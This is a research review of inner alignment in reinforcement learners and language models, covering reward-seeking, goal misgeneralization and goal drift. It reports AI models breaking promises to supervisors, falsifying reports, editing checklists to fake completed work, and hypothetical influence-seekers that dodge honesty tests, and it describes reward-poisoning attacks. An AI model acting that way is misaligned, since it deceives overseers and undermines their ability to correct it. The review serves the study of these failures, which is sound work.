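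In another experiment, food was hidden in boxes, and in one condition it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Opening them added nothing to fitness for 10,000 steps, but by the time the food appeared, the agent had already learned to open them. An observer who saw only the first half would have concluded that the agent had the wrong objective.

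Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Ackley and Littman (1991), who used simulated evolution to shape the evaluations that agents learn from. The evolved evaluations were closer to a learned forecast of reward than to a basic reward, and Ackley and Littman offered no general theory of which evaluations would be best.

Limited computing power is another reason for the gap. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) separates the designer's reward from the agent's internal one. In its experiment, an agent forages for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer's reward is the number of worms eaten. If the agent can look only a few steps ahead, it often sees no worm within reach and has no basis for choosing a direction. A small internal reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it explore systematically. This reward helped at intermediate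 planning depths but made no difference at depth 0, where the agent moves at random, or at depth 8 and above, where the agent can always plan a path to a worm.

The effect was larger when the agent planned without limit but could see a worm only by standing on it:

| Agent | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | about 1 |
| Random actions | 600 |
| Best internal reward | 7,450 |
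| Reference agent that keeps track of where it has looked | 11,530 |

The best internal reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call results like these "weak mitigation" of limited computation. If an inner learner had these limits, an outer loop would maximize the number of worms eaten by producing a learner that mostly pursues novelty. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. The best inner objective therefore depends on the inner learner's abilities, and one that suits a weak planner may stop suiting the same system if it later gets more time to plan.

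### Is reward the target?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. His argument concerns methods that make rewarded actions more likely. These methods use reward to change the agent, and Turner sees no reason why this should make the agent aim at reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which recognize trash and guide the arm. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it still has never been reinforced for pressing it. An agent that aims at a tidy room would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the agent to seek button presses instead. Selection for high reward doesn't show that an agent will seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always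 accompanies reward, such as the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum discussion of Turner's claim, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies with an argument based on in-context reinforcement learning. He compares two networks trained by the same simple algorithm to choose between two arms. One has no input, learns to pick left, and keeps picking left after the payoffs are swapped. The other is recurrent and receives its reward history. After the swap, it picks the wrong arm a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. Gwern concludes that an outer algorithm with no concept of reward as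 a goal can still produce an inner learner that optimizes reward.

Turner's own account of reinforcement predicts this exception. His robot could not perceive reward, so its early successes came from computations about trash. In an RL² bandit, only computations that respond to the reward in the input earn more than chance, so training strengthens those. His argument holds up better for the training reward, which the network never perceives, and for tasks like the colour-shape bandit, where another feature makes the observed reward redundant.

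It is unclear how much "optimizes reward" means here. Gwern takes the quick switch as a sign that the network has learned a model of the task and plans with it, but he also points out that a one-line rule that changes arms after enough failures could replace the network. Suppose the counter from the easy bandit plays a rigged machine, where the left arm always reports a coin but pays nothing, and the right arm pays a coin on one pull in ten and reports it accurately. The counter soon settles on the left arm and earns almost nothing. On this machine it behaves as a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it follows the reported reward rather than the coins actually paid. But the reports are its only evidence about coins, and it cannot plan to rig a machine itself. So an inner learner can depend entirely on observed reward without being able to tamper with it.

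Another participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* goes further than Gwern and expects every sufficiently capable learner to target reward, because it will choose the actions with the highest estimated sum of future rewards. The participant is assuming the point in dispute. Singh and colleagues' agents chose actions by estimated future reward, but that reward was different from the fitness used to select it.

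Turner has since accepted that language models learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain reward-directed computations that training could strengthen. This also complicates his case, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce reward optimizers.

Being shaped by feedback and acting on goals are also harder to separate in these systems than in the trash robot. *Two notions of a goal* argues that the two processes are separate in an agent whose training has ended, since it then only chooses actions, but occur together in continual learners such as humans. An in-context learner has fixed weights, yet feedback still changes its behaviour, so the end of training does not completely separate the two. A further question is whether feedback in the context can give it new goals as well as new knowledge about how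 to reach old ones.

### Reward-seekers and other fitness-seekers

"Seeking the training reward" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an AI safety organization, describes a family of objectives that would all do very well in training:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* aims for high reward on the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* aims only for the rewards that training will credit to its current action.
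- A *deployment influence seeker* aims to be the system that developers choose to use, even if this means giving up reward.

In this account, an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. For an RL² network, that is the whole trial, because the outer loop credits an early pull with coins from what RL² calls later episodes. The first two objectives usually lead to the same next pull, since coins already collected cannot change. They can differ when the training algorithm treats actions unevenly, for instance by capping how much it can strengthen any single action. Redwood Research thinks a return-on-the-action seeker might be less dangerous, because one action is rarely enough to seize control of anything, but has little confidence in this, since the seeker might find ways to cooperate across separate actions.

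The influence seeker would be harder to detect. Developers could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believed the offer should accept and so reveal itself, but an influence seeker would decline because accepting might prevent its deployment. If developers train away whatever these tests detect, they risk selecting for objectives that the tests don't detect.

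All three differ from a schemer, which seeks influence for the sake of some later goal and corresponds to Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive case. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers instead. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should perform well only as long as this serves its later goal. Training never uses that reasoning, so it may fade. Hubinger and colleagues expected a hidden objective to persist because nothing selects against it. The two arguments draw opposite conclusions from the absence of selection, and neither group measured which effect is stronger. Training might also produce a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn the same high score, instead of any of these types.

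These objectives also lead to different behavior when nobody supplies a reward. Some fitness-seekers might always act as if they were in training and guess what would have earned reward there. Others might give more weight to their remaining motivations as they become more confident that training is over. A slot-machine network that depends on observed reward can do neither, because it has nothing to follow once the reward disappears from its input. It also cannot seek influence in deployment, because its input does not distinguish deployment from training.

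### How far ahead the learner looks

Because J adds up a whole trial, it rewards an inner learner for giving up coins now in return for information it can use later. Suppose a known arm pays 0.6 coins on every pull. A second arm pays either 1 coin on every pull, with probability p, or nothing ever. One pull reveals which. With m pulls left, trying the second arm earns

pm + (1 − p) × 0.6(m − 1)

on average, compared with 0.6m for staying with the known arm. Trying it is better when

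m > 1.5(1 − p)/p.

If p is one half, it is worth trying with only two pulls left, even though it pays less on average on the next pull. If p is 1 per cent, it is worth trying only with at least 149 pulls left. *Meta-learned models of cognition* points out that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, so a well-trained network should make this trade-off at about the right point for the trials it was trained on.

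J does not specify what the network should do beyond the trial. Suppose the network was trained on trials of 100 pulls and is then allowed to play for 1,000. A network that stored the horizon in its weights would not try the 1-per-cent arm, because avoiding it was always correct in training, whereas a network that estimates how many pulls remain would try it. Both would have scored the same in training. The horizon, like the rest of the objective, can therefore be internalized or modelled.

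AdA improves over trials about twice as long as those it trained on, but this doesn't show which kind of network it is, because an agent can keep using what it has learned without giving up anything for the sake of the added episodes. Hubinger and colleagues count a longer run, or access to more memories, as itself a change of conditions that a deceptive model could use to infer that training is over.

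They also suggest that objectives are most likely to extend across weight updates when training requires planning across episodes. RL² requires this only until the end of the trial, and no update happens before then. Deployed agents whose memory never resets may have no obvious end point. Redwood Research points out that a system that treats its whole deployment as one long episode could find drastic plans worthwhile that would never be worthwhile within a short task. The slot machine is a mild example. Trying the 1-per-cent arm raises expected earnings by about 3.4 coins with 1,000 pulls left, but lowers them by about 0.2 with 100 left, so a network trained only on the shorter trials has gained nothing on average from the choice that is better over 1,000 pulls.

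## Experiments that separate the possible objectives

Several inner objectives can earn the same training score, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing something after training. In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed a direct way to do this in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of projects he hoped other researchers would take up.

### Changing the reward the agent sees

Hubinger proposed training an agent that receives its previous reward as part of its observation. After training, researchers would change the reward the agent observes and measure how well it does on the original reward and on the altered one. He recommended a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent could keep track of its rewards over many steps.

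In a reply to a reader, he predicted that an agent that has purely internalized its objective would either keep doing well on the original reward or do poorly on both the original and the new one. He expected an agent that purely models its objective to do poorly on the original reward and well on the new one.

Suppose a bandit has a red arm and a blue arm in random positions. In training, the red arm always pays a coin and the blue arm never does, and the network sees both the colours and its last payoff. At test, the red arm still pays, but the experimenters reverse the reports, so that a coin appears as 0 and an empty pull as 1. Over 100 pulls, three networks would score as follows:

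| Network | Coins paid | Coins reported |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls red | 100 | 0 |
| Tries red first, then follows the reports | 1 | 99 |
| Pulls at random | 50 on average | 50 on average |

The first two networks both earn 100 coins in training. During testing, the one that always pulls red behaves as Hubinger expects from internalization, and the one that follows the reports behaves as he expects from modelling.

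A fair test needs a task in which the agent could have learned what pays from something other than the reward channel, such as the colours here. On the plain slot machine with reversed reports, the counter described earlier would collect about 10.6 coins per trial while its input showed 89.4. It would look like a modeller, but its training offered no way to find the good arm except through the reward channel.

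Hubinger asked for two comparison agents. The first never sees its reward. If it does as well in training as the main agent, the reward channel was unnecessary, and the main agent may have ignored it. The second sees in advance the reward that each available action would bring at the next step. It could collect immediate reward without memory by picking the action with the largest number, so it shows what happens when following the reward channel is very easy. Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the reward signal or passing it through a randomly initialized network.

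Some results would stay ambiguous even with these controls. An agent that follows the altered number may be aiming at the number itself, or it may be using the number as evidence about coins, because it always was such evidence in training. An agent that does badly on both rewards may have internalized some third objective, or the unfamiliar inputs may have disrupted its ability to play. An agent that keeps earning the original reward may have internalized only a feature that still accompanies that reward, such as redness.

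No published experiment appears to have run the test as Hubinger described it. The nearest ones falsify the rewards that an in-context learner receives.

### Corrupted and reversed rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studied the decision-pretrained transformer, an in-context learner trained to predict the best action from a record of actions and rewards. At test, the transformer played five-armed bandits for 500 pulls. Each arm's average payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. On a random 40 per cent of pulls, an attacker added a fixed amount, different for each arm, to the reward the transformer saw. The researchers trained the attacker to lower the transformer's true reward, with a penalty for changes beyond a set budget.

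They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Random play would lose about 167 on average.

| Player | Regret with no attack | Regret under an attack trained against this player | Regret under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

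The attack made the ordinary transformer's regret about five times as large, so its choices depended on the rewards it saw. The transformer in the last row was trained further alongside a population of attackers, and it had to predict the actually best action from the falsified record.

Suppose, for example, that the best arm pays 0.9 on average and the next best pays 0.5. If the attacker subtracts 1.5 from 40 per cent of the best arm's rewards, their average falls to 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.3, and a learner that only averages rewards will choose the wrong arm. But 60 per cent of the rewards still cluster around 0.9, while the altered ones cluster around −0.6. A learner that allows for tampering can discount the lower cluster and still choose the best arm. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that their network does something similar, inferring the task from the record while allowing for the corruption.

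The adversarially trained network therefore uses observed reward as evidence about something other than itself. The ordinary network may do so too, but its training never penalized it for treating observed rewards as accurate. Whether an in-context learner treats rewards this way thus depends partly on whether the outer loop penalized it for doing so. The outer loop in these experiments supplied correct actions, so the results do not show that RL² training would have the same effect.

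The correction also worked against attackers that were not used in the network's training. The network's regret stayed between about 24 and 30 even when the attacker had been trained against a different algorithm. But the correction gave no advantage against random changes, and it worked much less well against attackers that could adapt to the history of the game. Against these attackers, regret rose to 88.1 for a network trained only against fixed attacks, compared with 37.1 for one trained against adaptive attackers. The team reported only the true reward, but Hubinger's test also requires the score on the altered reward.

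Laskin and colleagues kept the rewards accurate in their ten-armed bandit but changed which arms were good. Their RL² network failed to adapt. It may have stored a preference for the odd-numbered arms in its weights, which would be partial internalization, or the change may have disrupted its learning more generally.

Experiments on language models give conflicting results. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on classification tasks, with the models' earlier answers and the resulting rewards in the prompt. When the rewards were removed or inverted, the models did almost no better than they did without any earlier answers or rewards in the prompt. One version of the method still worked when 10 per cent of the rewards were inverted. The models could also learn when the labels were arbitrary numbered names.

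Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models improved almost as much with inverted scores as with correct ones, even when the prompt told them to exploit the rewards or reason about them. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also helped as much as real ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A model needs feedback to learn which arbitrary label goes with which kind of text, but when the prompt makes the aim clear, it can work towards that aim whatever the scores are.

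Neither result looks like pursuit of the inverted number, since a model that pursued it would give wrong answers on purpose and do worse than with no record. Kwon and colleagues' models kept to the original task, which is equally consistent with internalization and with a model that infers the user's intent from the prompt.

### Agents that run past the coin

Experimenters can test whether an agent has learned the reward or only a feature that accompanied it by separating the two after training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the team moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the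 obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a different reward.

Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

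Langosco and colleagues also ran a test much like Hubinger's thought experiment with the red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the team made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them, although there were only enough chests to use half.

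The colour result was less general than it looked. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Most of the first 100 preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal mainly through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

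Changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, could change the preference. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent therefore does not establish what another agent trained by the same procedure will pursue.

None of the agents in the coin and maze experiments could learn in context. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which carry no memory from one step to the next, so the agents could not use one failed episode to do better in the next. Ramanauskas and Şimşek confirm that the original maze agent had no recurrent parts. Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. The experiments show that an outer loop with a correct reward can still select a policy that follows the wrong feature.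 An agent with memory could in principle detect that running past the coin earns nothing, but, as in the colour and shape bandit, it would learn to use that information only if training rewarded doing so.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to tell a competent agent with the wrong objective from one that has merely stopped working. Given a path τ that the agent took, they compare two explanations:

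p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first averages over reward functions R the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over policies d with no assumed goal. The weights η represent how plausible each one was beforehand. In a small grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while the path of a policy that got stuck had a 0.07 probability. The same comparison could help interpret a side-channel test in which the agent does badly on both rewards. But the answer depends on η, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

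### Rewards beyond the episode

Hubinger's list includes a second test, which measures how far ahead an agent looks. Researchers would give the agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode and measure how often the agent uses it. For an RL² agent, the test would use the next trial instead of the next episode.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran a related experiment. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

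| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The team set the discount factor to zero, so the learning algorithm counted only the current reward. Under ordinary training, the agents learned to defect, as intended.

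The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop. It trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The inner algorithm was as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop kept copying learners that happened to cooperate and therefore scored well.

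A longer horizon explains only part of this. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if that loop added up rewards over more than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is already receiving the benefit. For a similar reason, Q-learning with no outer loop kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Giving up reward now for reward later is therefore not reliable evidence of a long-term objective.

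The team could mostly suppress cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited a different learner. The method worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks but also changed users' interests faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues' inner learners changed their weights, so this was not in-context reinforcement learning. But it may also be true of in-context reinforcement learning that an outer loop can produce far-sighted behaviour even when the designers made the inner loop short-sighted. One reader of Hubinger's list doubted that this should count as an inner alignment failure. The reader imagined a training scheme that scrambles an agent's weights after every failed episode. Given enough time, this scheme would tend to leave an agent that tries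 to succeed in future episodes, because that is what the scheme selects for. Hubinger agreed that one could call this an outer alignment problem, but considered it an important safety concern either way.

### Changing beliefs about what the grader rewards

A language model may know enough about its training to estimate the training reward without being shown its value. Experimenters can then change what the model believes about that reward, most easily through the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* varies whether the prompt includes statements that the model is in a test of reward hacking, that exploiting the reward would be misaligned, and that the experimenters do not want the model to do it. But a capable model may recognize such statements as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

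Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by changing models' beliefs through extra training. The study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on this information.

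They first tried documents about one party at a time, but this gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The measure is

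grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

The main subjects were four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between other parties changed little.

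In another test, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
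|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it less honest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

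To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

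These results count against some of the candidate objectives as full explanations of the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour. A model that pursued only fixed features, such as finished code, would have no reason to act differently when its beliefs about the grader changed, and a model that served its developers' intent would have followed the leadership. Modelling predicts sensitivity to the grader, although the relevant belief here is in the weights rather than the context.

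Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that seeks reward, one that seeks influence in deployment and one that hides a different goal could all side with the grader as long as its judgment matters to them. The method also was not designed to distinguish a model that cares about the whole episode from one that cares only about its current action.

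The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The documents may have changed more about the models than their beliefs, and the models did not always recall them when it mattered. The team had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed. The method also changes weights and supplies no rewards in context, so it tests a possible objective of language models but not in-context reinforcement learning.

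### What behaviour leaves open

Some differences between objectives never affect behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same, so no test can tell the doubled reward function from the original. Langosco and colleagues, citing work on inferring rewards from behaviour, distinguish this case from objectives that have agreed only in the situations observed so far. A new situation can tell those objectives apart, as moving the coin did. But researchers can run only finitely many tests, and they may be unable to stage the situations that matter most, such as one in which a model predicts with high confidence that nobody can correct it any more.

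Behaviour also depends on both beliefs and objectives. In the red and blue bandit, a network that follows the reversed reports might be pursuing high numbers, or it might be pursuing coins and treating the numbers as accurate. Training with unreliable reports can favour a network that treats the reports as evidence about coins, but a network that passes every such test could still have an objective that differs from collecting coins in some untested case. Identifying the objective is harder still if a model hides it, because the model's behaviour in a test then depends on whether it believes it is being tested.

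Evidence from inside the network could narrow the possibilities by showing what drives a choice. In the bandit, researchers could look for separate activations that track the arm's colour, the reported payoff and an estimate of the real payoff. They could then edit each one while holding the others fixed. If the choice followed the estimate even when the estimate disagreed with the report, the network would be using the report as evidence about the real payoff. Such edits could also create combinations of beliefs that are hard to produce by changing only the network's inputs.

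Finding a representation of value would not be enough to identify an agent's objective. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates their value. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it in all 114 cases. Reading the objective from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the broader problem that both behavioural and internal methods depend on assumptions about what it means to have a goal.

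Early evidence from the internals of large language models is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But a passage from Anthropic's report, quoted in the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the effects as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The finding shows that the representation influenced the model's behaviour, but doesn't establish that the model's objective was the grader's approval.

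## Whether goals can form without weight updates

A network can start a trial with no preference between two bandit arms and end it pulling the left one every time, without any change to its weights. It may have acquired a new goal, or it may only have learned how to reach one it already had. It is hard to tell which, partly because "new goal" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

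### Four senses of "new goal"

An *instructed goal* is one stated in the model's prompt. Two identical copies of a language model will buy different shares if one is told to minimize the carbon emissions of a share portfolio and the other is told to maximize profit. This is a clear case of modelling in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the model gets its objective from its input.

A *selected disposition* is a way of behaving that training has stored in the weights and that something in the context brings out. For example, a few samples of reckless advice may lead a model to give more of it. The samples bring out recklessness the model learned in training, just as a question in French brings out French it already knows.

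An *acquired value* is the worth that a state or action gains because rewards in the context followed it. The agent in Laskin and colleagues' dark room has no reason to prefer any square until it finds the one that gives a reward. After that, it heads for that square in every episode.

A *persisting aim* continues to steer behaviour after the instruction and reward that produced it are gone. Suppose an agent saves computing credits for a project, and its developers then cancel the project and make the credits worthless. If the agent keeps finding ways to collect credits, saving them has become an aim in itself.

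Researchers generally accept that instructed goals and acquired values can appear while the weights are fixed. A persisting aim would worry alignment researchers more than either, and is also harder to demonstrate.

### Making a learned reward worthless

Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may be pressing out of habit. The standard way to tell the two apart is outcome devaluation, in which researchers make the reward worthless after the animal has learned how to get it.

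*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a typical test. Mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The experimenters then gave them free access for 45 minutes to that drink or, on a different day, to one with another flavour. Afterwards the mice could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. Mice with little training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other one.

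The lever must not produce the drink during the test. If it did, a mouse could learn during the test that pressing no longer brought anything it wanted. Without rewards, an immediate drop in pressing has to come from combining two facts the mouse already knows, that the lever brings this drink and that it has had enough of this drink. An animal acting from habit keeps pressing. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that animals' behaviour tends to look goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. The effect is harder to produce in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally.

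Habit corresponds to the model-free system of the two-step task, and goal-directed action to the model-based one, which calculates an action's value when it needs it:

Q(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × v(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and v(o) is what the outcome is worth now. Suppose the left lever gives a red token on 90 per cent of pulls, the right lever gives a blue token on 60 per cent, and either token can be exchanged for one coin. With enough practice, both systems value the left lever at 0.9 and the right at 0.6. Then red tokens become worthless. The model-based system recalculates the left lever's value as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and pulls the right lever next. The model-free system still has 0.9 stored for the left lever, so it keeps pulling that lever.

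*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, a study of rats, turns such choices into a score:

(V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of presses on the lever whose reward has kept its value, and D is the number of presses on the other lever. In the token example, the model-based system would score 1 and the model-free system −1.

For a model with fixed weights, the whole experiment would take place in the context. The model would first play the levers and see the tokens and coins. In a separate stretch without levers, it would hand in red tokens and get nothing for them. The levers would then return with their results hidden, and the experimenters would record the model's next choice. Repeating the test after 10 pulls and after 200 would show whether a longer record makes the behaviour more rigid. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a similar test for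 agents that learn through weight changes in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but do not run it. In their version, experimenters could also tell the agent that the outcome is worthless. This is a weaker test with a language model, since a model that stops pulling may just be following what looks like an instruction.

A model could also fail because it has lost track of which lever gives which token, so the experimenters should ask it to name the token each lever gives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues more generally that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

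Continuing to pull left would still be ambiguous, because the model might be acting from habit or might have come to want red tokens for their own sake. To find out, the experimenters could remove the left lever and offer a new, unfamiliar way to get red tokens:

| What the model acquired in context | Next pull after red tokens become worthless | Uses the new source of red tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A means of getting coins | right | no |
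| A habit of pulling left | left | no |
| An aim of collecting red tokens | left | yes |

Only the last row describes a persisting aim. Which row applies would depend partly on the outer loop. If tokens always bought coins in training, an RL² network never needed to track their worth and would probably keep pulling left. If their worth sometimes changed during a training trial, the outer loop would have favoured a network that detected the change.

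### Rewards that make bad behaviour pay

Feedback in the context can make harmful actions valuable to a model. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, give the example of an agent whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The researchers identify two processes behind such cases, output-refinement and policy-refinement. They argue that tests on static datasets miss these processes because the model's actions in those tests don't affect what it reads later.

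The engagement goal came from the agent's deployment, so it is instructed, while controversy is an acquired value. If the operators announced that engagement no longer mattered, an agent that used controversy only as a means to engagement would stop pursuing controversy at once.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave models tasks where only cheating could earn a high reward, showed them their reward after each failed attempt, and told them to reflect on how to improve. In one task, cheating meant editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o mini did this in 2 per cent of runs with reflection but never in 10,000 independent attempts, and the rate for other models rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. Here too the instructions gave the models the goal of a higher reward, and the failed attempts and reflections made cheating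 an attractive way to reach it.

### Goal drift

A more direct way to look for new aims is to give an agent a goal and see whether it keeps to it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The prompt told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and the stocks that served one goal did not serve the other. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the competing goal without ordering it to change. The drift score is the fraction of its budget that the agent invests according to its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same fraction under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

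When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only" goal greatly reduced the drift. Much of the drift may therefore have come from an unclear prompt, with the agent treating the emails as evidence of what its employers wanted and reinterpreting the goal it had been given.

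Another experiment by Arike and colleagues is closer to the case of the computing credits. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means as a permanent objective. Longer profit phases led to more drift afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but after the longest phases it sometimes failed to sell those it already held.

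Follow-up tests suggest that this drift comes from habit rather than from profit becoming an aim. When the team replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then replaced everything the agent had said and done in that phase with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the worse the agent did when it had to return to its real goal. An agent that goes on producing nonsense is continuing a pattern, as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever, rather than pursuing something it has come to value. The team regard this evidence as only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

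The agents' own statements fit a persistent goal slightly better. At the end of the runs that combined a profit phase with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that conflicted with its instructions. But its context also contained a long record of its trades, and the model could have inferred the goal from that record, as an outside observer would.

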